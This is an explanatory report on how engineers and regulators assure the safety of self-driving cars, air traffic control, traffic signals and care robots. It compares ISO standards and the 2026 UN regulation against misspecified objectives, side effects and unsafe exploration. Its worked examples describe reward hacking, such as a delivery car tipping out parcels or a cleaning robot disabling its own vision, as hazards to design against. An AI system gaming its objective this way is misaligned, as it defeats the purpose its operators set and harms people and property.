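# Safety assurance of self-driving cars, aircraft, traffic control and care robots against misspecified objectives and unsafe exploration

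## Three kinds of accident, and how engineers certify machines

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that uses evidence to show that a machine will not cause more harm than society accepts. It applies to cars, aircraft, the computers that keep aircraft apart or time traffic signals, and the robots that help old or ill people at home. None of these machines is free of risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe once its risk is below a tolerable level, which differs from one use to the next. Engineers have made this risk very low for commercial jets, which had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about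 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

Engineers developed these methods for machines whose behaviour people specified in advance. In newer machines, software chooses more of the actions, and some of that software has learned its behaviour from data or practice. Such a machine can cause harm even when every component works. Its designers may have written its objective incorrectly, the objective may leave out something people want to protect, or the machine may try a dangerous action while learning.

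### Policy, reward function and reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it senses. Engineers can write a policy by hand or have a computer learn one. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: the system acts, a formula called the reward function turns each result into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the numbers grow. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe this for vehicles as a Markov decision process. That is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each such step. The training algorithm looks for the policy π that achieves

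$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over random factors such as traffic and weather. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 per minute, 100 points that arrive after 14 minutes are worth about 87 now. Some engineers instead minimise a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Either way, anything the designers wanted but did not express in r_t has no effect on which policy is best.

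### A delivery car and its reward function

Imagine a firm with a small driverless car that carries one parcel at a time from a depot to a front door. Its engineers choose this reward function:

- +100 when the scale under the parcel tray reads empty;
- −1 for every minute until then;
- −1,000 for hitting a person or another vehicle.

Two other ways of ending the trip score higher than an ordinary delivery by road, which takes 14 minutes, even though the terms look sensible. Trips are short, so we can leave discounting out of the calculation.

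| Behaviour | Time | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drive by road to the door | 14 minutes | 100 − 14 = 86 |
| Cut across the flower beds of a park to the door | 9 minutes | 100 − 9 = 91 |
| Tip the parcel out round the corner from the depot | 1 minute | 100 − 1 = 99 |

The ruined flower beds are a side effect, meaning harm that pursuing an objective causes to something the objective does not include. The category comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which sorts accidents in machine learning into five research problems. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. An objective that covers only the task gives everything else no value, so a tiny advantage (five points, for the car) is enough to decide the choice. The firm can add a penalty of 50 for driving on flower beds, but it must then also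 anticipate wet cement, garden hoses and sleeping cats. Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could find and penalise every such disruption.

Amodei and colleagues instead considered a general penalty for changing the surroundings. The simplest version measures how far the present state of the world differs from the state at the start. This would penalize a self-driving car for changes it didn't cause, such as shops opening and other drivers parking, and give it a reason to prevent them. A better version compares the world with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. But doing nothing can also be harmful. They give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, and a car that stops in the middle of a junction would be similarly dangerous.

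Tipping out the parcel is an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the written reward by behaviour that defeats its purpose. The engineers wanted parcels at doors, but the scale registers only whether the tray is empty. Amodei and colleagues trace many hacks to this kind of gap between a goal and the part of it that a machine can observe. In their example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can score well by disabling its own vision. Another cause they give is Goodhart's law, from economics, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Bleach use may normally rise with the amount of cleaning done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Their proposed remedies have limits. Capping the reward would not stop the delivery car, because tipping out a parcel earns no more than delivering it properly. Using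 several measures, such as the scale, a photograph and the customer's confirmation, would make hacking harder, but one behaviour might still satisfy all of them.

Unsafe exploration can occur even when the reward function is correct. A learning system sometimes has to try an action to learn its result, which can be harmful or irreversible. One common training rule, epsilon-greedy, replaces the policy's choice with a random action in a small share of cases. If the car makes one decision per second and one in a hundred is random, a 14-minute trip includes about eight random actions among its 840 decisions. These are harmless in a simulator, but on a street one of them may be full acceleration towards a crossing, and the car receives the 1,000-point penalty only after the collision.

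Amodei and colleagues observed that developers often avoid the problem in practice by writing an override into the machine. A robot helicopter learning to fly can have a fixed collision-avoidance routine that takes over when it gets too close to the ground. The researchers judged this adequate when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubted it would work for a power grid or a search-and-rescue mission. Developers can also let the system explore in simulation, or within bounds where it can recover from any mistake, as with a quadcopter high above the ground. Asking a person to approve each risky action works only if the system explores rarely and slowly enough for people to keep up.

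The two remaining problems on the 2016 list are scalable oversight and distributional shift. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when judging its work accurately is too expensive to do often. For example, the firm cannot interview every customer after every delivery. Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained in, as when a car trained in summer drives in snow. The system may then perform badly without any indication that its outputs are unreliable.

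*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a research agenda that proposed experiments for each problem but reported none. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that such failures might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the time, or that developers might correct them along the way without much harm. They also argued that bad objectives have common causes, such as goals that a machine can observe only in part, which recur in very different fields. This was their answer to the objection that a bad objective is one designer's lapse and calls only for more care in that case. If they are right, a standard can require a general check for these causes; otherwise, each design needs its own review. The list has since drawn criticism, but Ellis and colleagues adopted it for vehicles and assigned the remedies to the design and development stage. They cautioned that researchers had concentrated on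 agents in artificial environments rather than physical robots, and that these remedies alone would not be enough to assure a vehicle.

### A wrong objective without any learning

A misspecified objective is a reward function, cost function or written requirement that differs from what the designers wanted. Machines that do not learn can have one too. Many driverless vehicles have a modular design, in which one part builds a model of the surroundings and another plans a path. Ellis and colleagues described this design as the more common one in industry and government when they wrote. A typical planner computes a cost for each candidate path and picks the path with the lowest cost. If the delivery car had such a planner, with the same three numbers and their signs reversed, it would cross the flower beds on its first day.

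An objective can have the wrong weights as well as the wrong terms. The firm treated one minute saved as equal in value to one thousandth of a collision avoided. A risky manoeuvre that saves two minutes therefore improves the planner's score as long as it adds less than a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting someone. If the planner made one manoeuvre at this limit on each of a hundred trips a day, it would cause about one collision every five days, a rate no one at the firm would have agreed to.

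Written requirements fail in a similar way. Suppose the firm requires the car to stop whenever a person is within one metre. Even if its programmers implement this without error, the car will stop on a tram track because somebody is standing beside the car. It would pass what engineers call verification, the check that a system meets its written requirements. It would fail validation, the check that a system which meets those requirements does what its users and the public need.

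In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) describe an air traffic control program that is required to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. It can meet this requirement perfectly by grounding every flight. They propose adding the expected traffic to the requirement, with a minimum number of aircraft and a maximum wait for take-off. They make the same point about model checking, in which a computer searches all possible executions of a model of the system for one that breaks a requirement. Unlike testing, model checking can prove that bad behaviour never occurs, but they call it "garbage-in, garbage-out" because the proof is only as good as the model and the requirement people give it.

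Missing requirements are the harder case. Fisher and colleagues point out that authorities who license a pilot or a driver assume a good deal without testing it. No rule obliges a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft still has both wings, because any pilot would notice. Software that replaces the pilot will not treat a lost wing as a fault unless somebody has designed it to. They use the term "negative regulations" for the things that a system must never do but that nobody has written down, and they want regulators to state them explicitly. To find them, they propose going through everything that licensing authorities test or silently assume about a human, and turning each item into a property to check. This was a sketch, and they said that it needed further work and repeated use.

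### How engineers argue that a machine is safe

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm, with a rating of each risk. For the delivery car, a team would list hazards such as hitting a child at a crossing, a battery fire in the depot or blocking an ambulance. It would estimate how severe and how likely each one is, then add safeguards until the remaining risk is tolerable. Many standards require more rigour for higher-rated risks. A common scale runs from safety integrity level 1 to level 4, and the National Academies committee suggests level 1 for the traffic lights at an intersection and level 4 for the electronic flight controls of an aircraft. The analysis will include the flower beds only if someone on the team thinks of them. Amodei and colleagues found the same difficulty with penalties.

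The results go into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The firm might claim that its car will hit pedestrians no more often than a certain rate, divide that claim into smaller ones about detection, braking and speed, and support each with test results or a proof. Engineers describe the stated use with an operational design domain, the conditions they designed the system for, such as residential streets with a 30 km/h limit, in daylight and without snow.

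The boundary of this domain is less clear when a system has learned components. The National Academies committee warns that a learned model can't be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that existing methods have difficulty telling whether a new input lies inside. A street may satisfy every written condition and still look unlike anything in the car's training data. The committee also explains why the usual checks suit learned components poorly. The standard process, which engineers draw as a V, goes from requirements down to design and back up through tests against those requirements, but learned models do not come from a specification in this sense. In a system trained by reinforcement learning, the reward function is the closest thing to a specification, so an error in it is an error in the requirements.

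Fisher and colleagues identify three assumptions behind current approaches to certification: the possible hazards are finite, engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and the hazards do not change during the life of the system. But engineers may be unable to list every hazard in an open environment such as a city, and the hazards may change if a system keeps learning in service, because it may acquire behaviour that no one has assessed.

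Manufacturers can avoid this last problem with a frozen model, whose learned parameters are fixed before approval and do not change in service. A delivery car with a frozen model does not try random actions among pedestrians. But freezing does not prevent accidents during training, which may take place on public roads. It also does not fix a bad reward function. If the model learned in training to tip out parcels, every car in the fleet will keep doing so.

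Somebody must then accept the safety case. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body determining that a system complies with the regulations. In rail, for instance, the authorities rely on notified bodies, institutions that assess equipment against standards such as the European one for railway control software. Standards, usually written by expert panels, explain how to prove compliance. Some approvals carry over from one country to another. The United Nations regulation for driverless cars of June 2026 will allow this among the parties to one of its two underlying agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The alternative to independent certification is self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the authority steps in only afterwards, if at all, by investigating or ordering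 a recall. An independent assessor can question a reward function before anyone is hurt, provided that the rules direct attention to it, but under self-certification that task falls to the people who wrote the function.

The three-step scale below, which is not part of any standard, compares how fully the rules cover a hazard. A hazard is *covered* if the rules require evidence about it and engineers have an accepted method of producing that evidence. It is *partly covered* if the rules require evidence only in general terms, and *not covered* if the rules leave it out.

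A rule that requires a hazard analysis of the kind the National Academies committee describes partly covers the side effect of a car driving over flower beds. Harm in such an analysis includes damage to property and the environment, so the firm must give its assessor some account of what the car may drive over. But the rule does not require the firm to examine what its reward function omits, and no accepted method shows that a list of such omissions is complete. Fisher and colleagues also counted better ways of deriving the properties to check among the open research problems.

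### Regulation across domains in 2020

Fisher and colleagues compared seven kinds of autonomous system by the harm they could do, the complexity of their decisions and the amount of existing regulation.

| System | Potential harm | Complexity of decisions | Existing regulation, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | none | low | low |
| Autonomous trading system | high | low | low to medium |
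| Driverless train | very high | medium | high |
| Unmanned aircraft | very high | high | medium |
| Self-driving car | high | high | low to medium |
| Personal assistant software | low to medium | very high | low |
| Home assistant robot | medium | very high | low |

The ratings are the judgements of six specialists, not measurements. By these ratings, regulation was most extensive for trains, which run on tracks and have comparatively few decisions to make, and limited for cars and home robots, whose surroundings are much harder to predict. Even the railway rules did not cover real autonomy. A train gets permission to enter the next section of track from a control centre or trackside equipment, and Fisher and colleagues found it unclear how anyone could officially approve a train that decided this for itself.

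For cars they made a finer distinction, separating fast reactions such as lane keeping, rules such as the highway code, and principles for situations that no rule covers. They considered existing techniques and regulations sufficient for checking software that handles reactions and rules, and saw the principles as the weak spot. They gave no test results to support this confidence, which concerns verification, or checking that software follows a rule. The delivery car's planner could always obey the highway code and still assign the wrong penalty to a collision.

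Home assistant robots had the least settled regulatory position, as authorities treated them sometimes as industrial robots, sometimes as medical devices and sometimes as ordinary electrical goods. Fisher and colleagues argued that any new behaviour such a robot learns after delivery needs checking against the regulations. Either the robot goes out of use during the check, or engineers need a method fast enough to check the behaviour while the robot operates.

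They found that, as of 2020, most existing standards contained little or nothing about autonomy, or about uncertainty, which they thought made autonomy both more necessary and more dangerous. They named a few recent exceptions, including a 2016 British guide to the ethical design of robots and a series of projects at the engineering association IEEE, one of them on fail-safe design for autonomous systems. That project has since become a standard, IEEE 7009. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists it among the documents that offer initial guidance and mentions a companion, P7009.1, in preparation, but still calls for a faster pace. In 2025 the National Academies committee found much the same gap for machine learning. Many current safety standards did not directly consider it, and some explicitly forbade certain uses of it.

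## What the rules for cars and traffic signals require

Car makers work with voluntary standards and with laws. Expert panels at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write the standards, which set out how to analyse hazards and what evidence to collect. Governments write the laws, which determine whether a vehicle may go on sale or drive itself on a public road. Both have grown since 2020, when Fisher and colleagues rated the regulation of self-driving cars as low to medium. In 2022 ISO published a standard on harm that occurs without any malfunction, and in 2024 it published a document on artificial intelligence in vehicles. A United Nations forum adopted a regulation for driverless cars on 24 June 2026.

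### Faults: ISO 26262

ISO published ISO 26262, *Road vehicles: Functional safety*, in 2011 and revised it in 2018. It covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example because of a broken wire or a mistake in the braking software. Engineers rate each hazard, in a particular driving situation, on three scales.

| Scale | Question | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
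|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could someone be hurt? | S0: no injuries | S3: death, or injuries that may be fatal |
| Exposure | How often is the car in this situation? | E0: practically never | E4: more than 10% of operating time |
| Controllability | Could the driver or others still avoid the harm? | C0: generally yes | C3: fewer than 90% could |

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. If none of the ratings is zero, the standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding them. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums require only ordinary quality management.

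Suppose the brakes of the delivery car fail to respond as it approaches a crossing at 30 km/h. A pedestrian hit at that speed can die, so the team chooses S3. The car spends far more than a tenth of its time on streets with people close by, which gives E4. Nobody is on board to pull a parking brake, and the pedestrian has perhaps a second to get out of the way, which gives C3. The sum is 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. If the car had a driver, and at least 90 per cent of drivers could stop it with the parking brake, controllability would be C2 and the hazard would get ASIL C.

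At level D, engineers should show that random hardware failures will violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take almost three years to drive that many hours.

The firm's badly weighted planner would cause far more collisions than that, since it accepts up to a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting someone to save two minutes, but its engineers have nothing to rate under ISO 26262. If they had specified a safer weight and a programmer had mistyped it, the standard would treat the error as a fault. Here the software uses the weight they specified, and the standard excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it works as designed. A ruined flower bed is rated S0 whatever caused it, because ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people.

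Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki examined how well the first edition fitted learned software in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). They recommended widening the definition of a hazard to include harm from complex interactions between people and a vehicle that has not malfunctioned. They found that many of the required software techniques assumed code that a programmer writes line by line. The standard calls for a complete specification of each component, whereas a training set is only a collection of examples. They advised against end-to-end learning, in which one model turns camera images into steering commands, because the standard calls for a system whose parts engineers can check separately. The 2018 edition still gave no guidance on machine learning.

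### Harm without a fault: ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles: Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that are dangerous even when they work as designed. One cause is poor performance, such as a camera missing a cyclist against a low sun. Another is what the standard calls an insufficiency of specification, meaning that the description of what the car should do is incomplete or wrong in a way that can lead to harm. This is the closest concept in the car standards to a misspecified objective.

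Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They address the known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the car or restricting its use, and they search for the unknown ones. They look mainly for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into a danger. For the badly weighted planner, a triggering condition might be a late parcel combined with a pedestrian close to the kerb. The engineers must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep watching for new hazards after release.

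Part of that argument is usually statistical. If a harmful event occurs at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, a firm needs

$$e^{-\lambda T}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{that is}\qquad T\ge \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

hours without such an event. For a rate of one per million hours, this means three million hours. The delivery firm, with a hundred 14-minute trips a day, would need about 350 years. Road testing alone therefore can't settle the matter, so firms also rely on simulation and analysis, and the quality of the simulator becomes part of the evidence.

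Longer testing does not reveal problems that nobody counts. ISO 21448 takes its definition of harm from ISO 26262, so a test programme that follows it can record three million hours without harm while the car drives across a park every day. An annex gives advisory guidance on specifying a driving policy and on machine learning. The standard only partly covers misspecified objectives, because it requires evidence about wrong specifications but engineers have no accepted way to show that they have found them all.

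### Safety cases and learned components: UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, published by the American standards organisation UL in 2020, requires a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision, and an independent assessment of that case. It lists many topics that the safety case must address or justify leaving out, including maintenance, people who misuse the vehicle and the data that engineers used for training, but it sets no pass mark for driving. The lists can alert a team to hazards it had overlooked, but they help with a hazard specific to one firm's reward function only if someone on the team or among the assessors makes the connection.

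ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the two ISO standards to learned components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO publishes before it has agreement on a full standard. It covers a component's requirements, data, testing, safety argument, and checks during operation. The requirements come from the analysis of the whole vehicle. If that analysis contains a wrong trade-off between speed and safety, engineers can follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still produce a component that reliably makes the same wrong trade-off.

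On the three-step scale, the four documents compare as follows.

| Document | Misspecified objective | Side effects | Unsafe exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| ISO 21448 | partly covered | partly covered, injuries only | not covered |
| UL 4600 | partly covered | partly covered | partly covered |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | partly covered | partly covered, injuries only | partly covered |

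The grades for exploration reflect that all four documents mainly concern finished vehicles, whose models normally no longer learn. UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 get a partial grade because they require the safety argument to remain valid after release, and a car that kept learning would put that argument in doubt. Prototypes that learn on public roads are a separate case. The guideline for road tests is J3018, from SAE International, the engineering society whose levels of driving automation the industry uses. It mostly covers the training and duties of the human safety driver.

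### The UN regulation of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the same technical rules under two treaties. They are UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. Both apply from SAE Level 3 upward, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At Level 3, the car drives itself in some situations, such as on motorways, and a person must take over in others. Adaptive cruise control and similar aids remain under separate rules. Regulation 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), two categories of light vehicle, L6 and L7.

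Neither text became binding on the day of the vote. Twelve parties, including the European Union, voted for the global technical regulation, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026). Each government now decides through its own procedure what to adopt. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, which means the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported roughly one month.

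Both texts contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, found no quantitative performance requirements. It quotes several driving requirements for an automated driving system (ADS), including that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that the system must aim to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid.

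*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) reviews the European Union's draft rules for driverless cars and proposes changes where it finds problems. One clause it examines requires a car to leave "sufficient space" to the vehicle in front and to restore the gap after another driver cuts in. To test a car against this clause automatically, someone has to choose a distance and a time limit, and a bad choice would itself be a misspecified objective. Fixed rules can also be too rigid. Most people would forgive a car for crossing a solid line to avoid a child, and a test that fails the car for doing so would reward the wrong behaviour.

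#### The competent and careful driver

The regulation's general standard is that an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. This is stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. When the Scottish Law Commission advised on British law, it discussed three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through his own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some of those it consulted thought all three were too low.

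This standard is useful for detecting misspecified objectives, because an assessor can apply it to the car's behaviour without knowing the reward function. No careful driver would cut through a park to save five minutes or tip a parcel out round the corner. But the manufacturer chooses how to make the comparison. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows the forum's papers, treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers are to explain how they apply it, and no approach is presumed better than another. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver or with rules for good behaviour. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances, could serve as such rules. A manufacturer that compared only crashes per kilometre would satisfy the general concept but miss behaviour such as cutting through the park or tipping out the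 parcel.

UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date for the guidance, about two months after Regulation 185 can take effect.

#### Audits, safety case and simulation

A manufacturer must run a safety management system, the set of responsibilities and procedures by which a company finds and controls risks from the first design to the last car on the road. The January draft required periodic internal and external audits of it, carried out independently. An audit can establish that the delivery firm has a procedure for reviewing its reward function and that somebody signed the review, but this doesn't show that the function is right. Some of the July 2026 proposals for the guidance would weaken even the expectations about procedures. One would delete the expectation that firms actively develop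 their staff's competence through structured training, and have the authority check only that training plans exist and that the firm maintains them. Another would remove the word "effective" from a sentence about communication channels.

The main requirement is a safety case, in which the manufacturer must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. This involves defining the safety objectives, identifying the hazards and validating the system for its operational design domain. The authority can question the case and require further tests. This lets an outsider ask what the planner is optimising, which is more than ISO 26262 offers, but doesn't oblige the outsider to ask. Sidley, Inside Global Tech and UNECE list no duty to disclose or justify a reward function.

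The assessment rules also have gaps. In a paper for a meeting in October 2026, the United Kingdom compared the requirements in Regulation 185 with the part that governs how authorities assess them. It found that some requirements have no assessment provision and vice versa, and it asked whether to keep, simplify or remove the assessment part. When a requirement has no assessment provision, a manufacturer knows what it must achieve but not what evidence will satisfy the authority.

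Evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Nobody can drive the millions of hours needed to test for rare events, so the regulation sets criteria for the credibility of simulators. The manufacturer must understand its simulation tools and their limits, and the authority judges whether the tools suit the purpose. For collisions, a firm can check a simulator by replaying real braking manoeuvres in it and comparing stopping distances. A simulator can pass such checks and still contain no flower beds or ambulances, so a policy trained in it would have had no chance to learn not to block an ambulance.

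#### Reporting from the road

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their cars, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use the findings to update their hazard analysis. The cars must store data on what the system did. These requirements are the part of the regulation best suited to errors that nobody anticipated, since they do not need a complete list of hazards made beforehand, though they depend on which occurrences count as safety-relevant.

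Some of the requirements are still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a paper in which the European Commission proposed objective, measurable criteria for classes of occurrence, thresholds based on the change in speed during an impact, a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and an explicit process for feeding findings in service back into the approval. The recovery plan matters for frozen models because a fault in the reward function can show up in many cars at once. A British paper for the same meeting noted that the definition of a "critical occurrence" used logically inconsistent language.

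The Commission also wants to use early signs of danger, such as near misses. Its researchers tested two measures, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time until a collision at current speeds, on American recordings of everyday driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The measures scored 0.883 and 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of crashes from normal driving. These are good results for such simple measures, but both track closeness to another vehicle, so a car that blocked all traffic on a street without touching anyone would look safe.

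#### Learning and updates

Regulators have mostly dealt with unsafe exploration by expecting software not to learn in service. By early 2021, an expert at the UN forum's working party on automated vehicles had described continuous learning in individual cars as an unsettled regulatory issue, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September 2022 the motoring federation FIA told the working party that it preferred supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples instead of by trial and error, and called this a conservative position. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also records that the manufacturers' association OICA agreed that new versions of approved software containing AI need approval too.

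In May 2023, OICA argued in a joint position paper with CLEPA, *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), that the existing vehicle regulations still worked for machine learning as manufacturers then used it. The representative of the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, praised the paper's practice of testing the software, freezing it and then deploying it. The forum's own recommendations, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), followed in June 2024. They advise manufacturers to validate AI systems before deployment, and say that updates must not significantly change certified functions without a renewed certification. This is guidance, and its effect depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted. The size of a software change can be a poor guide, since a small change to a reward function can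 greatly alter a policy's behaviour and a change to millions of model parameters may have no visible effect.

The January draft of the 2026 regulation contained a statement on artificial intelligence, which CLEPA, the association of car-parts suppliers, and OICA had tried to clarify in December 2025 with their *ADS* (2025). Work continues in a second phase until 2029, and its programme includes the adaptation of software parameters, thresholds for system updates and end-to-end AI, according to a list on GlobalAutoRegs. For end-to-end systems, Japan proposed first identifying the issues, then discussing whether the systems need their own requirements, and only then changing the text. Its concerns were limited insight into the systems' decisions, results that are hard to reproduce and difficulty in finding the cause of an accident. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had objected to such designs on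 similar grounds nine years earlier.

In an October 2026 paper, the Netherlands proposed a different approach to updates, an "AI management system" under which regulators would examine how a company handles data, validation and changes to its models. One stated benefit is that manufacturers would not need a new approval for each model update. This would help a firm correct a bad reward function quickly, but it would also let a firm introduce one without an outsider seeing the new version first. Protection would then depend on audits and reports from the road.

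These rules partly cover unsafe exploration by approved cars. Freezing the model is an accepted way to prevent it, and the duty to validate a system before deployment encourages manufacturers to use it, but the clearest statement on updates is only a recommendation. Exploration during development, before approval, is still left to national rules on road tests.

#### Harm short of a crash

A driverless car can do serious harm without hitting anything, for instance by stopping in front of an ambulance. Hazard lists in this field tend to focus on impacts and passengers. An example list in the *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, covers collisions with moving or stationary objects, and harm to passengers from hard braking, doors, electric shock, fire, medical emergencies and assault, but does not include blocking an ambulance.

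The UN regulation covers ambulances mainly through traffic law. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's summary, lists compliance with traffic rules among the duties, and those rules generally require drivers to give way to emergency vehicles. Priority vehicles and "road safety agents" are also on the list for the second phase. This shows that members want to do more on the subject, though the 2026 text may already address it.

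A related difficulty is where a car stops after a failure. Under the regulation, a car that can't continue must reach a mitigated risk condition, which is a stable stop. In July 2026 the drafters of the guidance removed provisions on the choice of stopping place from one of its examples. They deferred the case in which the chosen place contributes to a collision before the car has moved away. A stationary car scores well on almost any measure of collision risk, so a planner with a large penalty for collisions and none for obstruction would favor stopping wherever the car happens to be.

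In May 2026 a representative of the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals among "other road users", a term on which many of the duties depend. The experts replied that an annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. They postponed the proposal until July. At the time of the vote, animals such as sleeping cats were therefore left to the test scenarios, and their legal status was undecided.

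Property gets even less attention. The regulation's central test is unreasonable risk to the people in the vehicle and other road users, and the European Union's 2022 rule uses nearly the same words. The safety case must therefore include a side effect only if it could injure someone or break a traffic law. Damage to the flower beds, for example, counts only because driving through a park is illegal.

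### Self-certification in the United States and permits in California

In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it is sold. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues and enforces. By law, these standards must be specific and objective. They cover things such as brakes, mirrors and lights. Sidley noted in March 2026 that there was no federal regulation for automated driving systems. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully certify a driverless car without submitting evidence about its driving policy.

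Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, shows what such a certificate involves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*, Tesla had certified all of these cars itself. When the first of them began work in Austin in 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into an estimated 1,000 vehicles. It asked what data Tesla had used, and whether the company had assumed that some standards did not apply to a car of this design. These questions concern equipment and paperwork. NHTSA can investigate dangerous driving separately and press for a recall, but by then the cars are on the road. Federal certification before sale covers none of the three kinds of accident.

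The American vote for the global technical regulation did not change this. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory starts its own process and can notify the forum that it is unable to adopt the text. Sidley expected that the United States would almost certainly not add the text to its regulations, though it might still influence guidance. In July 2026 NHTSA began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, work zones and interactions with emergency responders. The comment period runs until July 2027.

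According to NHTSA, states regulate drivers and the operation of vehicles. California uses this power to require permits for self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Before road tests, the manufacturer must test the car under controlled conditions that resemble the intended ones. For tests without a driver, it must also describe the operational design domain, maintain a link to a remote operator, and give the police and fire services a plan for dealing with the car.

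These permits partly cover unsafe exploration, since they regulate the stage at which a car would explore on public roads. They limit who may test, where, and with what supervision, but not what a learning algorithm may try. A trained safety driver can override a random swerve if there is time, but at city speeds the driver may have less than a second.

California also has a rule for driverless cars that get in the way of emergency crews without crashing. Under a state law, AB 1777, whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can send a company a message marking out an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Police can also send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Two minutes is a long time for an ambulance that is already stuck, but the rule works whatever the car's objective is.

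### Traffic signals and the conflict monitor

The computer that controls a traffic signal can also have a bad objective, but engineers have long fitted signals with a physical safeguard. In American practice, the roadside cabinet holds both the controller and a separate device called the conflict monitor, which measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps. A technician sets which movements may run at the same time, often with small wire links on a card in the monitor, so a change to the controller's software cannot alter these settings. If two movements that may not run together both show green, the monitor disconnects the controller and switches the junction to flashing lights until somebody resets the device.

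TS 2, a standard of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, requires the monitor to act on a conflict that lasts 450 milliseconds and to ignore one shorter than 200 milliseconds, since lamps can overlap briefly when they switch. The monitor also acts when an approach shows no light or when a yellow is too short.

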